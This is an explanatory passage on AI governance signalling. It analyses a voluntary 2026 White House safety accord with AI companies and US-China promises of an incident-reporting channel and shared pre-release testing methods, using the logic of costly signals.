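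In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and no court could enforce it. In terms of the earlier example, the penalty is close to zero, so a benign company and a hostile one would sign equally readily. That could change if the auditor's findings were published.

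On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). CSET's brief had warned that signals sent together can contradict one another, and that companies' interests may differ from their government's. A Chinese advisor who read the accord and Trump's promise could conclude that some American executives wanted to slow down but Trump didn't.

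In official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States and China both promised a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

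Opening a communication channel requires almost no sacrifice from either government, so a rival can infer only that the other side sees some value in avoiding accidents and misunderstandings. A hostile government could want that too, since it would gain nothing from an accidental crisis. The channel can still help by letting one side explain an alarming event before the other retaliates. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for similar reasons, but their arms race continued.

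Shared testing methods might be more useful in the long run. If both countries ran the same tests and accepted each other's results, negotiators would have a starting point for rules that inspectors could check. The first real report through the incident channel would also be more informative than the agreement to create the channel. A government that admitted a serious accident in one of its own laboratories would give its rival embarrassing and possibly useful information, which a government planning to race in secret would be much less willing to do.
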